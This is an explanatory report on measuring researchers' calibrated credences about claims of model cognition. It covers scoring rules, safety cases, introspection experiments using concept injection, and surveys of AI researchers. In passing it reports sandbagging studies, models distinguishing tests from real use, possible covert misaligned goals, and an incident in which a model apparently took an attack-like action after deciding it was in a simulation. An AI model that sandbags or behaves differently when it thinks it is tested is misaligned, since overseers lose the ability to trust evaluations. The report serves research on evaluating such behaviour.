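# Eliciting calibrated researcher credences on contested claims about model cognition

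## Credences, calibration and claims about what happens inside a model

Large language models, the text-generating programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, are easier to test than to understand. Anyone with access to a model can give it an exam and count the right answers. Researchers also want to know what a model internally represents, knows, monitors or intends. Statements about these things are claims about model cognition. For example, "this model is introspective" means that the model reports its own internal states by accessing them. "This model sandbagged" means that the model hid its true capability by underperforming on a test.

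Researchers disagree about claims like these, and nobody keeps a reliable record of how confident the field is in any of them. Other fields have methods that could produce such a record. Most of these methods use probabilities that people assign to claims, so it matters what those probabilities mean and how to judge them.

### What a test score leaves open

Suppose a model answers 40% of the questions on a biology test when its developer expected 70%. A second team can check that score by rerunning the test, so the argument is about the explanation. The score would be the same whether the model doesn't know the biology, answered wrongly because of the question format, or knows the answers and withheld them.

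Experiments only partly settle claims about model cognition. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK AI Security Institute, discusses a widely cited study of sandbagging in which researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about hazardous subjects, and its accuracy fell. This shows that the model can underperform on request, but it is little evidence about whether the model tends to do so unasked, and the result fits equally well with the hypothesis that models follow instructions. The critique also objects to the common practice of inferring mental states from scores. Models can tell test transcripts from ordinary conversations at better than chance, but the claim that they "know" when somebody is testing them is about cognition and needs more evidence. An image classifier, for example, can separate indoor from outdoor photographs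 without knowing where its own computer is.

Asking the model about its internal states does not help much either. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, notes that a model may correctly describe itself as a transformer-based language model only because it was trained to. Lindsey therefore requires that a description be accurate and also depend causally on the internal state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. Conversation alone cannot establish this dependence, so Lindsey's experiments alter the model's internal activity directly.

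The AI developer Anthropic defines misalignment as a "latent property of a specific computation" in its August 2026 Risk Report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. A reasonable person who fully understood the computation would have to find it unethical, illegal or otherwise clearly objectionable, and it must be able to influence the output, but it need not be observable. A model could meet that definition even if everything it wrote looked harmless. Evidence bears only indirectly on claims about such computations, and informed people who have read the same papers can have quite different degrees of confidence in them.

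### Credence, calibration and discrimination

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim, from 0% to 100%. In betting terms, someone with a credence of 70% that a model sandbagged should think 70 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the claim turns out to be true.

A single outcome cannot refute a credence of 70%, because that credence allows for either result. The quality of credences can be judged only over many claims that have been settled by a criterion agreed beforehand. It has two components, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated credences match outcomes. When a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a credence of 70% turn out true. Discrimination is how well the credences separate true claims from false ones, whatever their calibration.

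A researcher can have one without the other. For example, three hypothetical researchers each give credences to the same ten claims, five of which turn out to be true.

| Claims | Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | true | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 5 | false | 50% | 99% | 80% |
| 6 | true | 50% | 1% | 20% |
| 7 to 10 | false | 50% | 1% | 20% |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, since half of the claims she put at 50% were true, but her credences don't help anyone decide which claims to believe. Ben sorted the claims well, with eight of the ten on the right side, but he is badly overconfident because the claims he called 99% certain came true 80% of the time. Cara sorted the claims exactly as Ben did, and her credences match the outcomes.

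Ben's fault is easier to correct than Ann's. A reader who knows his record can take his 99% to mean 80% and get all the information Cara gives, but no adjustment will make Ann's probabilities informative. Real forecasters can be overconfident in the way Ben is. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but only half the time when that probability was 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

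Ten claims are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 80% to each of five independent claims, the chance that exactly four come true is only about 41%. Judging someone's calibration on claims about model cognition would require many settled claims.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a credence and an outcome into a number. The commonest for yes-or-no claims is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between credence and outcome:

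Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the credence in claim i, and yᵢ is 1 if that claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower is better. A credence of 90% costs (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the claim is true and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is false. Always answering 50% costs 0.25. (Brier's own version also counted the probability of the opposite outcome, so that his scores run from 0 to 2 and are double the modern ones.)

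In the invented example Ann scores 0.25, Ben 0.196 and Cara 0.16. The reason for the differences becomes visible if one groups each person's forecasts by the credence stated. The Brier score is then the sum of two averages:

average of (credence − share true)² + average of (share true) × (1 − share true)

The first average measures miscalibration. It is zero for Ann and Cara and 0.19², or about 0.036, for Ben. The second average falls as discrimination improves. It is 0.25 for Ann and 0.16 for both Ben and Cara. Ben's overconfidence added 0.036 to his score, but his better sorting lowered it by 0.09 relative to Ann's.

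A low score can also reflect easy questions. In Brier's sample of ten forecasts it rained three times, and a forecaster who said 30% every day would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale without distinguishing rainy days from dry ones. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. Lu (2025) points out in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* that Brier scores from different question sets are not directly comparable, because the sets differ in difficulty. If nine in ten proposed claims about model cognition were false, a researcher who gave every claim a credence of 10% would score 0.09, which could be mistaken for expertise.

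The other standard rule is the logarithmic score, which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. With lower again better, it is

−ln(p) if the claim is true, and −ln(1 − p) if it is false

A credence of 90% receives a penalty of 0.105 if the claim is true and 2.303 if it is false. Certainty in a claim that turns out false receives an infinite penalty. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, for independent events, the total penalty ranks people by the probability they gave to everything that happened. For Cara that probability is 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 1 in 150. For Ann it is 0.5¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and for Ben it is about 1 in 11,000.

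Ben beats Ann by the Brier score, but by the logarithmic score he does worse than somebody who knew nothing (an average of 0.93, against 0.69). There is a good case for using the harsher logarithmic score where a decision depends on near-certainty, as some safety decisions do. But one careless 100% on a claim that turns out false permanently ruins an otherwise excellent logarithmic score, which may be why the Brier score is more popular for scoring people.

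### Why the Brier score is proper

Brier worried that forecasters would choose numbers to suit the scoring method instead of the weather. A proper scoring rule removes that incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

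For the Brier score the proof takes three lines. Let a researcher believe a claim with probability p and report q. By her own lights, the score she expects is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term of the last line does not depend on the report q, so she cannot change it. The second term is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) gives the same two terms. If her belief is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 90%, and 0.30 for a report of 100%.

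If the penalty were the plain gap between credence and outcome, without the square, the same researcher would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honestly saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would encourage exaggeration. Counting how often someone lands on the right side of 50% is a better rule, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes it as proper but not strictly proper, because forecasts on the same side of the threshold, such as 51% and 99%, get the same score. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) proves it by showing that the expected score has a single peak at the true probability.

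All of this assumes that people care about their expected score. Someone who wants to finish first among fifty competitors may do better by exaggerating their credences, and a researcher with a public position to defend has other reasons to adjust the credence they report.

### Belief, disagreement and accuracy

"How confident is the field?" can mean what its members believe on average, how far they disagree, or how often beliefs of this sort prove right. An average credence answers only the first question. Ten researchers who all say 50% have the same average as five who say 5% and five who say 95%, but the first group is unsure and the second is split into camps. A funder deciding whether to pay for a decisive experiment would want to know which is the case. Answering the third question requires outcomes to compare the credences with, no matter how many credences are collected.

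Readers of a survey can easily mistake agreement for accuracy. Summerfield and colleagues recount that by 1978 linguists and primatologists felt close to a breakthrough in teaching apes human language. A survey that year would probably have found high credences and little dissent. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace documented every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, raised a similar concern in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated responses from the kind of survey at issue there.

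Four instruments could each supply part of the record. In a survey, many researchers answer the same questions separately, and the organisers publish the spread of answers. In structured elicitation, a smaller group of experts follows a fixed procedure, usually private estimates, then discussion, then revision. The organisers often finish by pooling the credences, or combining them into one number by a formula. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim turns out true by an agreed criterion, so observers can read the price as a probability. In a living review, editors summarise the evidence and update the summary on a stated schedule or whenever important new evidence appears. A survey measures belief and disagreement most directly, while a market price does not show who disagrees with whom. With any of these instruments, someone has to settle the claims and score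 the answers before their accuracy can be known.

### Who would use the numbers

The most demanding users would be developers who write safety cases and the regulators who read them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes the standard definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Many safety cases for AI rest on the claim that the model cannot do something dangerous because it failed the tests. Failed tests support that claim only if the model did not sandbag, so the safety case depends partly on a claim about the model's cognition.

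*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much confidence each part of a safety case needs. Its example is a small fragment of a safety case on cyber misuse, with seven components that must all hold. For 95% confidence in the whole fragment, each component needs 99.3%, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. At 90% each, confidence in the whole falls to 48%. The calculation treats the components as independent, and the requirement might ease where several different lines of argument support the same claim. Even so, it is hard to see where a justified 99.3% about a model's inner workings would come from. A source that is right 99.3% of the time would miss about one claim in a hundred, and one that is right 95% of the time would miss five, so even telling them apart takes a track record of around a hundred settled claims.

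Developers mostly state their confidence in words. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) was "moderately confident" that the model lacked consistent, coherent dangerous goals. METR reviewed the report and thought some of its conclusions about the model's propensities "may be overconfident". It said the model could in theory be doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would miss, though it considered this unlikely. A reader cannot tell whether Anthropic and METR were ten percentage points apart or forty. In 2026 Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Nobody can later score these judgements because they have no numbers attached.

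Businesses that buy AI systems are in a weaker position than regulators. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a fictional robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its robots. One danger is that the agent covertly pursues its own goals. The developer's safety case for the underlying model would help such a company, but developers do not currently make these safety cases available. An independent record of expert credences would at least give the company a starting point.

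Funders, by contrast, have a problem with timing. They withdrew wholesale from ape-language research after Terrace published his negative results. If researchers' doubts were already growing before then, collecting their credences each year might have revealed this earlier and let funders cut back gradually.

Lawmakers already argue over claims of this kind. A follow-up letter to Anthropic from US Rep. Casar's office about the cybersecurity incidents of 2026 quotes the company's account of its Mythos 5 model. According to that account, the model worked out that one of its actions would be a real attack unless the setting was a test, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation." Casar's office takes this wording at face value, although the right response depends partly on whether the model believed it was in a simulation or only wrote that it was.

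## Turning "this model is introspective" into questions with answers

The dispute about introspection in language models shows how a broad claim about model cognition can become questions that experiments can settle. Several teams have run closely related tests and agree on most of the results, but they disagree about what the results show. Part of that disagreement is over what "introspective" means.

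### Injecting a thought and asking about it

The experiments build on a technique that Lindsey calls concept injection. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations of Anthropic's Claude models after prompts such as "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average activations for other words, and treated the remainder as the model's internal pattern for bread. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, added the bread pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. In control trials, he asked the same question without injecting anything.

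Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of injection trials and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, affirm an injected thought and name the right concept, so detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept didn't count. But the 20% rate comes from the layer and injection strength that worked best, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

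The answer also had to report the detection before it mentioned the concept. Besides accuracy and causal dependence on the internal state, Lindsey's criteria for introspective awareness include internality, which means that the model must not work out its state by reading its own output. This rule serves that criterion. His remaining criterion, that the model must register the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, is harder to test. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may say "love" only because that word has become more likely. Lindsey concedes that he did not demonstrate this criterion directly. His indirect evidence is that the model says "yes" when asked whether it detects a thought, which a push towards "love" would not produce by itself. To check that the injected patterns did not simply make "yes" more likely, he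 injected them while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer is no, and the model did not say yes more often.

In another experiment, Lindsey put a word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word. Models usually called it an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations that preceded the reply, Claude Opus 4.1 more often accepted the word as its own. This worked best at a different layer from the one that worked best in the detection test, so "introspection" may cover several mechanisms even within one model.

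### Detecting without identifying

Lindsey's success rate combines noticing an injection with naming the injected concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) measured the two separately, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of usable answers but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

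About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". A model that could read the content of an injection should at least make related mistakes, such as "butter" for "bread", but these models did not. When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, Qwen detected injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, especially with injections at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model names the concept correctly, it is mostly because the injection keeps pushing it towards the word.

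Some of their controls also weaken the case for detection. At many layers, Qwen under injection was about as likely to report an injected thought in a different model as in itself. Even at a setting where those two rates differed widely, it said yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts in itself more often than that, so a tendency to say yes explains part of the effect but apparently not all of it.

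An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence of direct access to internal states. The authors lost confidence in this reading when they put the question about the model itself into a similarly long prompt and those reports became rare too. They still tentatively conclude that open models seem able to introspect.

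### What produces the report

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the circuit behind detection, mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Lindsey is a co-author, so this work is not independent of the original. The team found "gate" features, patterns of activity that push the model towards answering "no" and are strongest when researchers inject nothing. An injection activates many weaker features in earlier layers, and these suppress the gates. When the team reset the leading gates to their uninjected values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept depended largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's result.

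The circuit is relevant to an objection from Victor Godet, who found that injection made one model more inclined to say yes, even when asked whether 1 + 1 = 3. If a push in a single direction explained detection, injecting the difference between two concept patterns and injecting its opposite could not both trigger a report. But both did 23% of the time for pairs of concepts that the model usually detected. Godet later found above-chance detection in a task that did not involve answering yes or no.

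Macar and colleagues also showed that training can make a model score low on a task it can mostly do. When they removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

### The "gaslight" control

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, grant that models detect injections and ask what the detection consists of. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone does not reveal. The second is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation about another representation. A simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activations grow unusually large would be accurate and depend causally on the internal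 state, but it would not meet the second condition.

Some published tests do not even establish privileged access. In one, a model is given examples labelled according to its own activations and must predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier given only the input text did at least as well, so success does not require access to the activations.

Lindsey's test establishes privileged access, because the injection leaves the text unchanged. But the test has only normal and injected trials, so "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept such as sushi. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", it reported an injection in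 0% of control trials, 11% of injection trials and 48.5% of gaslight trials.

Singh and colleagues then offered the models a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. None of the models reliably told the two interventions apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but say they have not shown that it is absent.

How clearly a model failed depends on the yardstick. These are the answers of Llama 3.1 70B, in per cent, under one of the two prompt wordings:

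| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a concept | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Added the gaslight text | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Singh and colleagues reasonably count this as a failure, because the model split the injection trials almost evenly between the two kinds of interference. But the model answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after the gaslight text. Averaged over the three rows, it was right 45% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. These results come from the layer and strength at which the model did best, which makes it look better than it would at other settings. Two people who had bet on opposite sides of whether the model "can tell the difference" could both claim to have won.

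Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that detecting an anomaly inside the network counts as introspective access by Lindsey's criteria, as long as the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the change into an answer. In their own test, which also avoids yes-or-no answers, they inject a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model must give the position or answer "none". Three smaller open models found the right position in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, against 10% for guessing, with concepts the team had selected because they worked well. One of the models often failed to recognise when nothing had been injected, correctly answering "none" in 63% of such trials on average, and in only 13% with one way of labelling the positions.

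### A simple classifier as a yardstick

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues tried to find out whether a model that locates an injection is doing something difficult or something easy. They showed nine numbered sentences to OLMo 3 32B, an open model with published snapshots from throughout its training. They injected a pattern into one sentence and asked the model which one it was. On the same trials, they trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify the sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

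Early in training, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the version without training as an assistant, the probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. The probe reached 37.2% on the untrained network, whose weights were random. So the information was easy to recover long before the model could report it, and Rubin and colleagues argue that reporting it need not imply broader access to the model's own computation. They do not claim to have ruled out introspection, and they have not shown that the model uses the same information as the probe.

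Their result also shows how much the answer depends on the task. Macar and colleagues found that a base model from the same OLMo family often reported detecting an injected thought when there was none. Rubin and colleagues' base model located an injection nearly nine times out of ten, though only about four times out of ten when they injected at a later layer. Researchers could therefore cite data for either a confident yes or a confident no to "Does the base model introspect?"

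### Separating words from facts

Several narrower questions are mixed together in the broad claim, and the evidence on them is uneven.

| Narrower question | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Does the model report injections more often than it raises false alarms? | Yes, for several models at suitable settings |
| Does it reliably name the injected concept? | No, in the models tested so far |
| Can it tell an injection from a suggestive prompt? | Not reliably in the open models tested; Singh and colleagues had no access to Claude's activations |
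| Does the report come from a representation of the model's own state? | No agreed test |

The first three are questions of fact, though people still have to agree on thresholds. The last is partly about what "representation" means, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

Definitions of introspection differ in how much they require. One that Lindsey reviews, by Comsa and Shanahan, requires only an accurate self-report with a causal link to the state it describes. A model could meet that definition by reading its own transcript. Song and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the process be more reliable than any an outsider could carry out with the same amount of computation or less. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the researchers they criticise define introspection functionally, but object to the stronger meaning that readers may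 take from a phrase like "introspective awareness".

Suppose two researchers agree on all the facts. Both give 95% to a weak definition being met and 10% to a strong one. When someone asks for their credence in "this model is introspective", they also have to decide what the word means. If w is the weight that a researcher puts on the weak definition, then

credence in the broad claim = w × 95% + (1 − w) × 10%

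One researcher puts 80% weight on the weak definition and reports 76% + 2% = 78%. The other puts 20% on it and reports 19% + 8% = 27%. A survey would record a gap of 51 percentage points between them, even though they agree about everything an experiment could show. If a referee later adopted the weak definition and declared the claim true, their Brier scores would be about 0.05 and 0.53, which would wrongly suggest that the first researcher had understood the model far better.

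The same averaging can hide a real disagreement. If two researchers weight the weak and strong definitions equally, one who gives them 95% and 5% will report 50%, and so will one who gives them 60% and 40%.

It is better to ask researchers for their credence under each definition of "introspective" and, separately, for the weight they give each definition. Experiments can bear on the credences but not on the weights, which depend on how people use the word or what they want it for. People can change the weights by agreement. Lindsey, for example, proposes keeping "introspection" for a model's access to its internal states and using "self-modeling" when a model predicts its own behaviour.

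### From a test result back to the broad claim

Once the definition is fixed, Bayes' rule says how far a planned experiment should move someone's credence. Suppose a researcher starts at 50%. She thinks the model would pass a certain test with probability 80% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. Then

credence after a pass = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 73%

credence after a failure = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.10 / 0.45 ≈ 22%

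The two pass rates determine how much she can learn from the test. Singh and colleagues object, in effect, that an anomaly detector would pass the two-answer test about as often as a model with second-order representations. If the pass rates were 80% and 75%, a pass would raise her credence only from 50% to 52%. The gaslight control is valuable because it should lower the pass rate of a model that detects only that something is odd.

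A conditional question asks how likely one thing is if another happens. For example, the researcher above should answer 73% to "If the model passes this test, how likely is it to be introspective in the strong sense?" Asking for her starting credence and her answers for both a pass and a failure makes it possible to check her reasoning. The two answers, weighted by the chance of each result, must average to her starting credence: 0.55 × 73% + 0.45 × 22% ≈ 50%. Someone who starts at 50% but expects to end up above 50% after either result has made a mistake.

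Nobody can score the 73% until the broad claim is settled, which may never happen. But her numbers also imply a 55% chance of a pass, which can be scored once the experiment is finished.

Conditional questions are also useful when an experiment may never take place. Organisers could ask, "If an outside team gets access to Claude Opus 4.1's activations by the end of 2027, will the model pass the three-answer test?" If no team gets access, they cancel the question and score nobody. But access can itself be evidence about the result, because a company might be more willing to grant it when it expects the model to do well. Forecasters may therefore have a higher credence that the model will pass if a team gets access than that it would pass if someone forced the company to grant access.

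### Finding the experiment on which two people differ

Two researchers who want to make progress on a disagreement can list possible experiments, privately write down how likely they think a pass is in each, and compare their estimates. In an invented example, Dana gives the broad claim 80% and Eli gives it 20%, using the same definition. They also agree on how likely a pass is in each experiment if the claim is true and if it is false.

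| Test | Pass rate if true | Pass rate if false | Dana expects a pass | Eli expects a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | 95% | 85% | 93% | 87% |
| Three answers, with gaslight trials | 80% | 30% | 70% | 40% |

Their predictions are 6 points apart on the two-answer test and 30 points apart on the three-answer test. When two people agree on the pass rates, the gap between their predictions is the gap between their credences multiplied by the difference between the pass rates, which for the three-answer test is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Each expects to beat the other's Brier score by the square of the gap between their predictions, which is 0.09 for the three-answer test and less than 0.004 for the two-answer test. The three-answer test is therefore much more useful for finding out whose view predicts better.

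After a pass, Dana would be at 91% and Eli at 40%. After a failure, they would be at 53% and 7%. The gap between them would shrink from 60 points to about 51 after a pass or 47 after a failure, so they would need several such tests to come close to agreement.

Dana and Eli might instead disagree about what a pass would mean. Suppose Eli thinks the model has a 70% chance of passing the three-answer test even if the claim is false, perhaps because the gaslight text is easy to recognise. He would then put the probability of a pass at 72%, almost the same as Dana. But a pass would raise Dana's credence in the claim to 91% and leave Eli's at 22%. They should first look for a control that rules out Eli's explanation, such as a subtler gaslight text.

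### A question that somebody can settle

One possible question is whether Qwen3-235B-A22B will distinguish injected concepts from prompted ones by 30 June 2027. Lederman and Mahowald found frequent detection in this model, and Singh and colleagues did not include it in their three-answer test. Before anybody gives a credence, the organisers would have to specify the following.

| Part | Wording |
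|---|---|
| Model | The released weights of Qwen3-235B-A22B, with thinking mode off and no further training or modification |
| Task | 400 trials, each with a different injected concept; the model chooses between "injection", "prompt manipulation" and "neither", using Singh and colleagues' published instruction prompt |
| Control | 400 trials with their gaslight text and 400 with no intervention; the team chooses layer and strength on other concepts beforehand |
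| Threshold | Yes if the model labels at least 60% of injection trials and 60% of gaslight trials correctly, and answers "injection" in at most 5% of trials with no intervention |
| Judge | A named referee outside the team, who reruns the released code and counts the model's first answer digit; the referee's decision is final |
| Date | The first team to register the test publishes its results by 30 June 2027; otherwise the organisers cancel the question |

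Most of these details respond to problems in the existing experiments. Choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts prevents the team from reporting only its luckiest setting. The threshold removes the ambiguity in Llama's results, which would have failed on all three counts. Counting digits avoids a problem Lederman and Mahowald had with their AI grader, which was sometimes too lenient in judging whether a model had named the right concept. The 60% line is arbitrary, and with 400 trials of each kind, chance alone could move a result by about five points either way, but everyone would know the line before forecasting.

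A yes would still establish much less than "this model is introspective", because it would cover only one model and a disturbance that does not occur in ordinary use. People who ask whether models introspect often want to know whether to trust a model's account of its reasons, and a model that can detect an injected pattern may still give unreliable accounts. Even a clear pass would prove little to someone who thinks introspection requires second-order computation. Singh and colleagues say that passing their three-answer test would not establish such computation.

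A "no" would also be limited evidence, because trained denials can mask much of an unmodified model's ability, as Macar and colleagues showed by raising Gemma's detection rate. If the question allowed modified models, a "yes" could be misleading instead, since developers can train models specifically to detect injections. Rivera and Africa did this and reached a detection rate of 95.5%, which may reflect the training more than any general capacity. The question could even become meaningless for future models if the test becomes part of their training data.

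Organisers can recover some of what the precise question leaves out by asking several narrow questions with different weaknesses, including some about a model's reports on its ordinary reasoning. They can also keep the broad question and state its definitions separately. They would then ask each researcher in advance how a pass or a failure on each test would change their answer to that question.

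## Surveys of researchers

A survey is the cheapest way to find out what many researchers believe. The best-documented surveys of AI researchers cover related claims, but they don't ask whether a particular model is introspective or has sandbagged.

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether language models could understand language. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) asked people from several fields whether current systems are intelligent. Two other surveys asked about subjective experience, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed authors at leading AI conferences, and *Futures with Digital Minds*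 (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed a smaller group chosen for its expertise. In 2026 CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled a panel of alignment researchers and a wider online community on disputed claims about AI.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | Form of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | May to June 2022 | 327 NLP researchers | Agree or disagree, four points |
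| Dreksler and colleagues | May 2024 | 582 AI researchers | Probabilities or years |
| Højer and colleagues | November 2024 to January 2025 | 303 researchers in several fields | Agree or disagree, four points |
| Caviola and Saad | February to March 2025 | 67 invited participants | Probabilities |
| CaML | Summer 2026 | 14 panellists, then an open forum | Agree to disagree, eleven points |

### Who counts as an expert

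Survey organisers first have to decide whose beliefs they want to know. Caviola and Saad asked how likely it was that digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience, would exist by 2040. The median answer was 50.5% among specialists in digital minds, 50% among experts in AI research and policy, 35% among philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 15% among professional forecasters. The overall median was 40%, but it would have been lower with fewer specialists and more than the seven forecasters who took part.

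None of these groups is obviously the right one. Specialists know the arguments best, but people are more likely to specialise in digital minds if they already find them plausible. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many such people. Their participants gave a median probability of 4.5% that digital minds would exist by 2025. A year earlier, AI researchers surveyed by Dreksler and colleagues gave a 1% probability that AI systems with subjective experience already existed. Caviola and Saad's figure is higher even though they counted only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare.

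AI researchers know how the systems work, but Dreksler and colleagues note that they may lack the theoretical frameworks that philosophers of mind and neuroscientists use. When the question is whether a model sandbagged, the best-informed people may work for the company that built it, which has an interest in the answer. It seems best to publish each group's answers separately, as Caviola and Saad did, and let readers decide how to weigh them.

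### Who answers

Michael and colleagues defined their population as everyone with at least two papers in the previous three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of these 6,323 people, 327, or about 5%, completed the survey. The sample was far from random, so it can't be assumed to have the margin of error of a random sample that size, which would be about five percentage points on a result near 50%. Twitter brought in 37% of the respondents, and 58% were from the United States, compared with 35% of ACL members.

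Location made a large difference to the answers. On whether language models could understand language, 61% of respondents in the US agreed, against 31% in Europe. The overall result was 51%, which implies that about 37% of all respondents outside the US agreed. If the US share had been 35%, as it is among ACL members, the result would have been

0.35 × 61% + 0.65 × 37% ≈ 45%

The narrow majority would have become a minority. The correction is rough because ACL members are not quite the population the survey targeted.

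Reweighting by country does not help if people's opinions affect their willingness to answer, and nobody can detect such an effect from the answers alone. Suppose researchers who think models could understand language were twice as likely to take part as those who think they couldn't. The odds of agreement in the sample would then be twice the odds in the population, and 51% in the sample would correspond to 34% in the population.

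A neutral invitation reduces self-selection. Dreksler and colleagues emailed 10,550 randomly selected authors, telling them only that the survey was about AI. Of the 9,407 whose emails arrived, 582 (6.2%) responded, and each received the equivalent of $50. The response rate was barely higher than the NLP survey's, but researchers with strong views on machine consciousness had no special reason to open this email. They could still have left when they saw the questions, though 86% of respondents completed every part.

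Højer and colleagues advertised a survey about intelligence on mailing lists and social media, and they acknowledge that it may have attracted people unusually interested in the subject. Respondents whose research goal was to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent. If the survey attracted too many of them, its overall result of 29% agreement is somewhat too high. The result also depends on the mix of career stages. About 56% of students agreed that current systems are intelligent, compared with about 23% of senior researchers, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have shown about 40% agreement.

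### What the question says

In the NLP survey, 51% of respondents agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". That statement is about what is possible, not about the language models of 2022. Michael and colleagues label the result "LMs understand language", a much stronger claim, but respondents never saw that label. When the statement also allowed for models trained on images and other data, 67% agreed.

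The survey did not define "understand". Michael and colleagues thought any definition would beg the question or strike some respondents as objectionable, so they told people to use the word as they thought the field should use it. Many respondents complained that this made the questions harder, though only 3% to 5% called them ill-posed. The result therefore combines beliefs about models with preferences about how to use a word, which is also the problem with a single credence in "this model is introspective".

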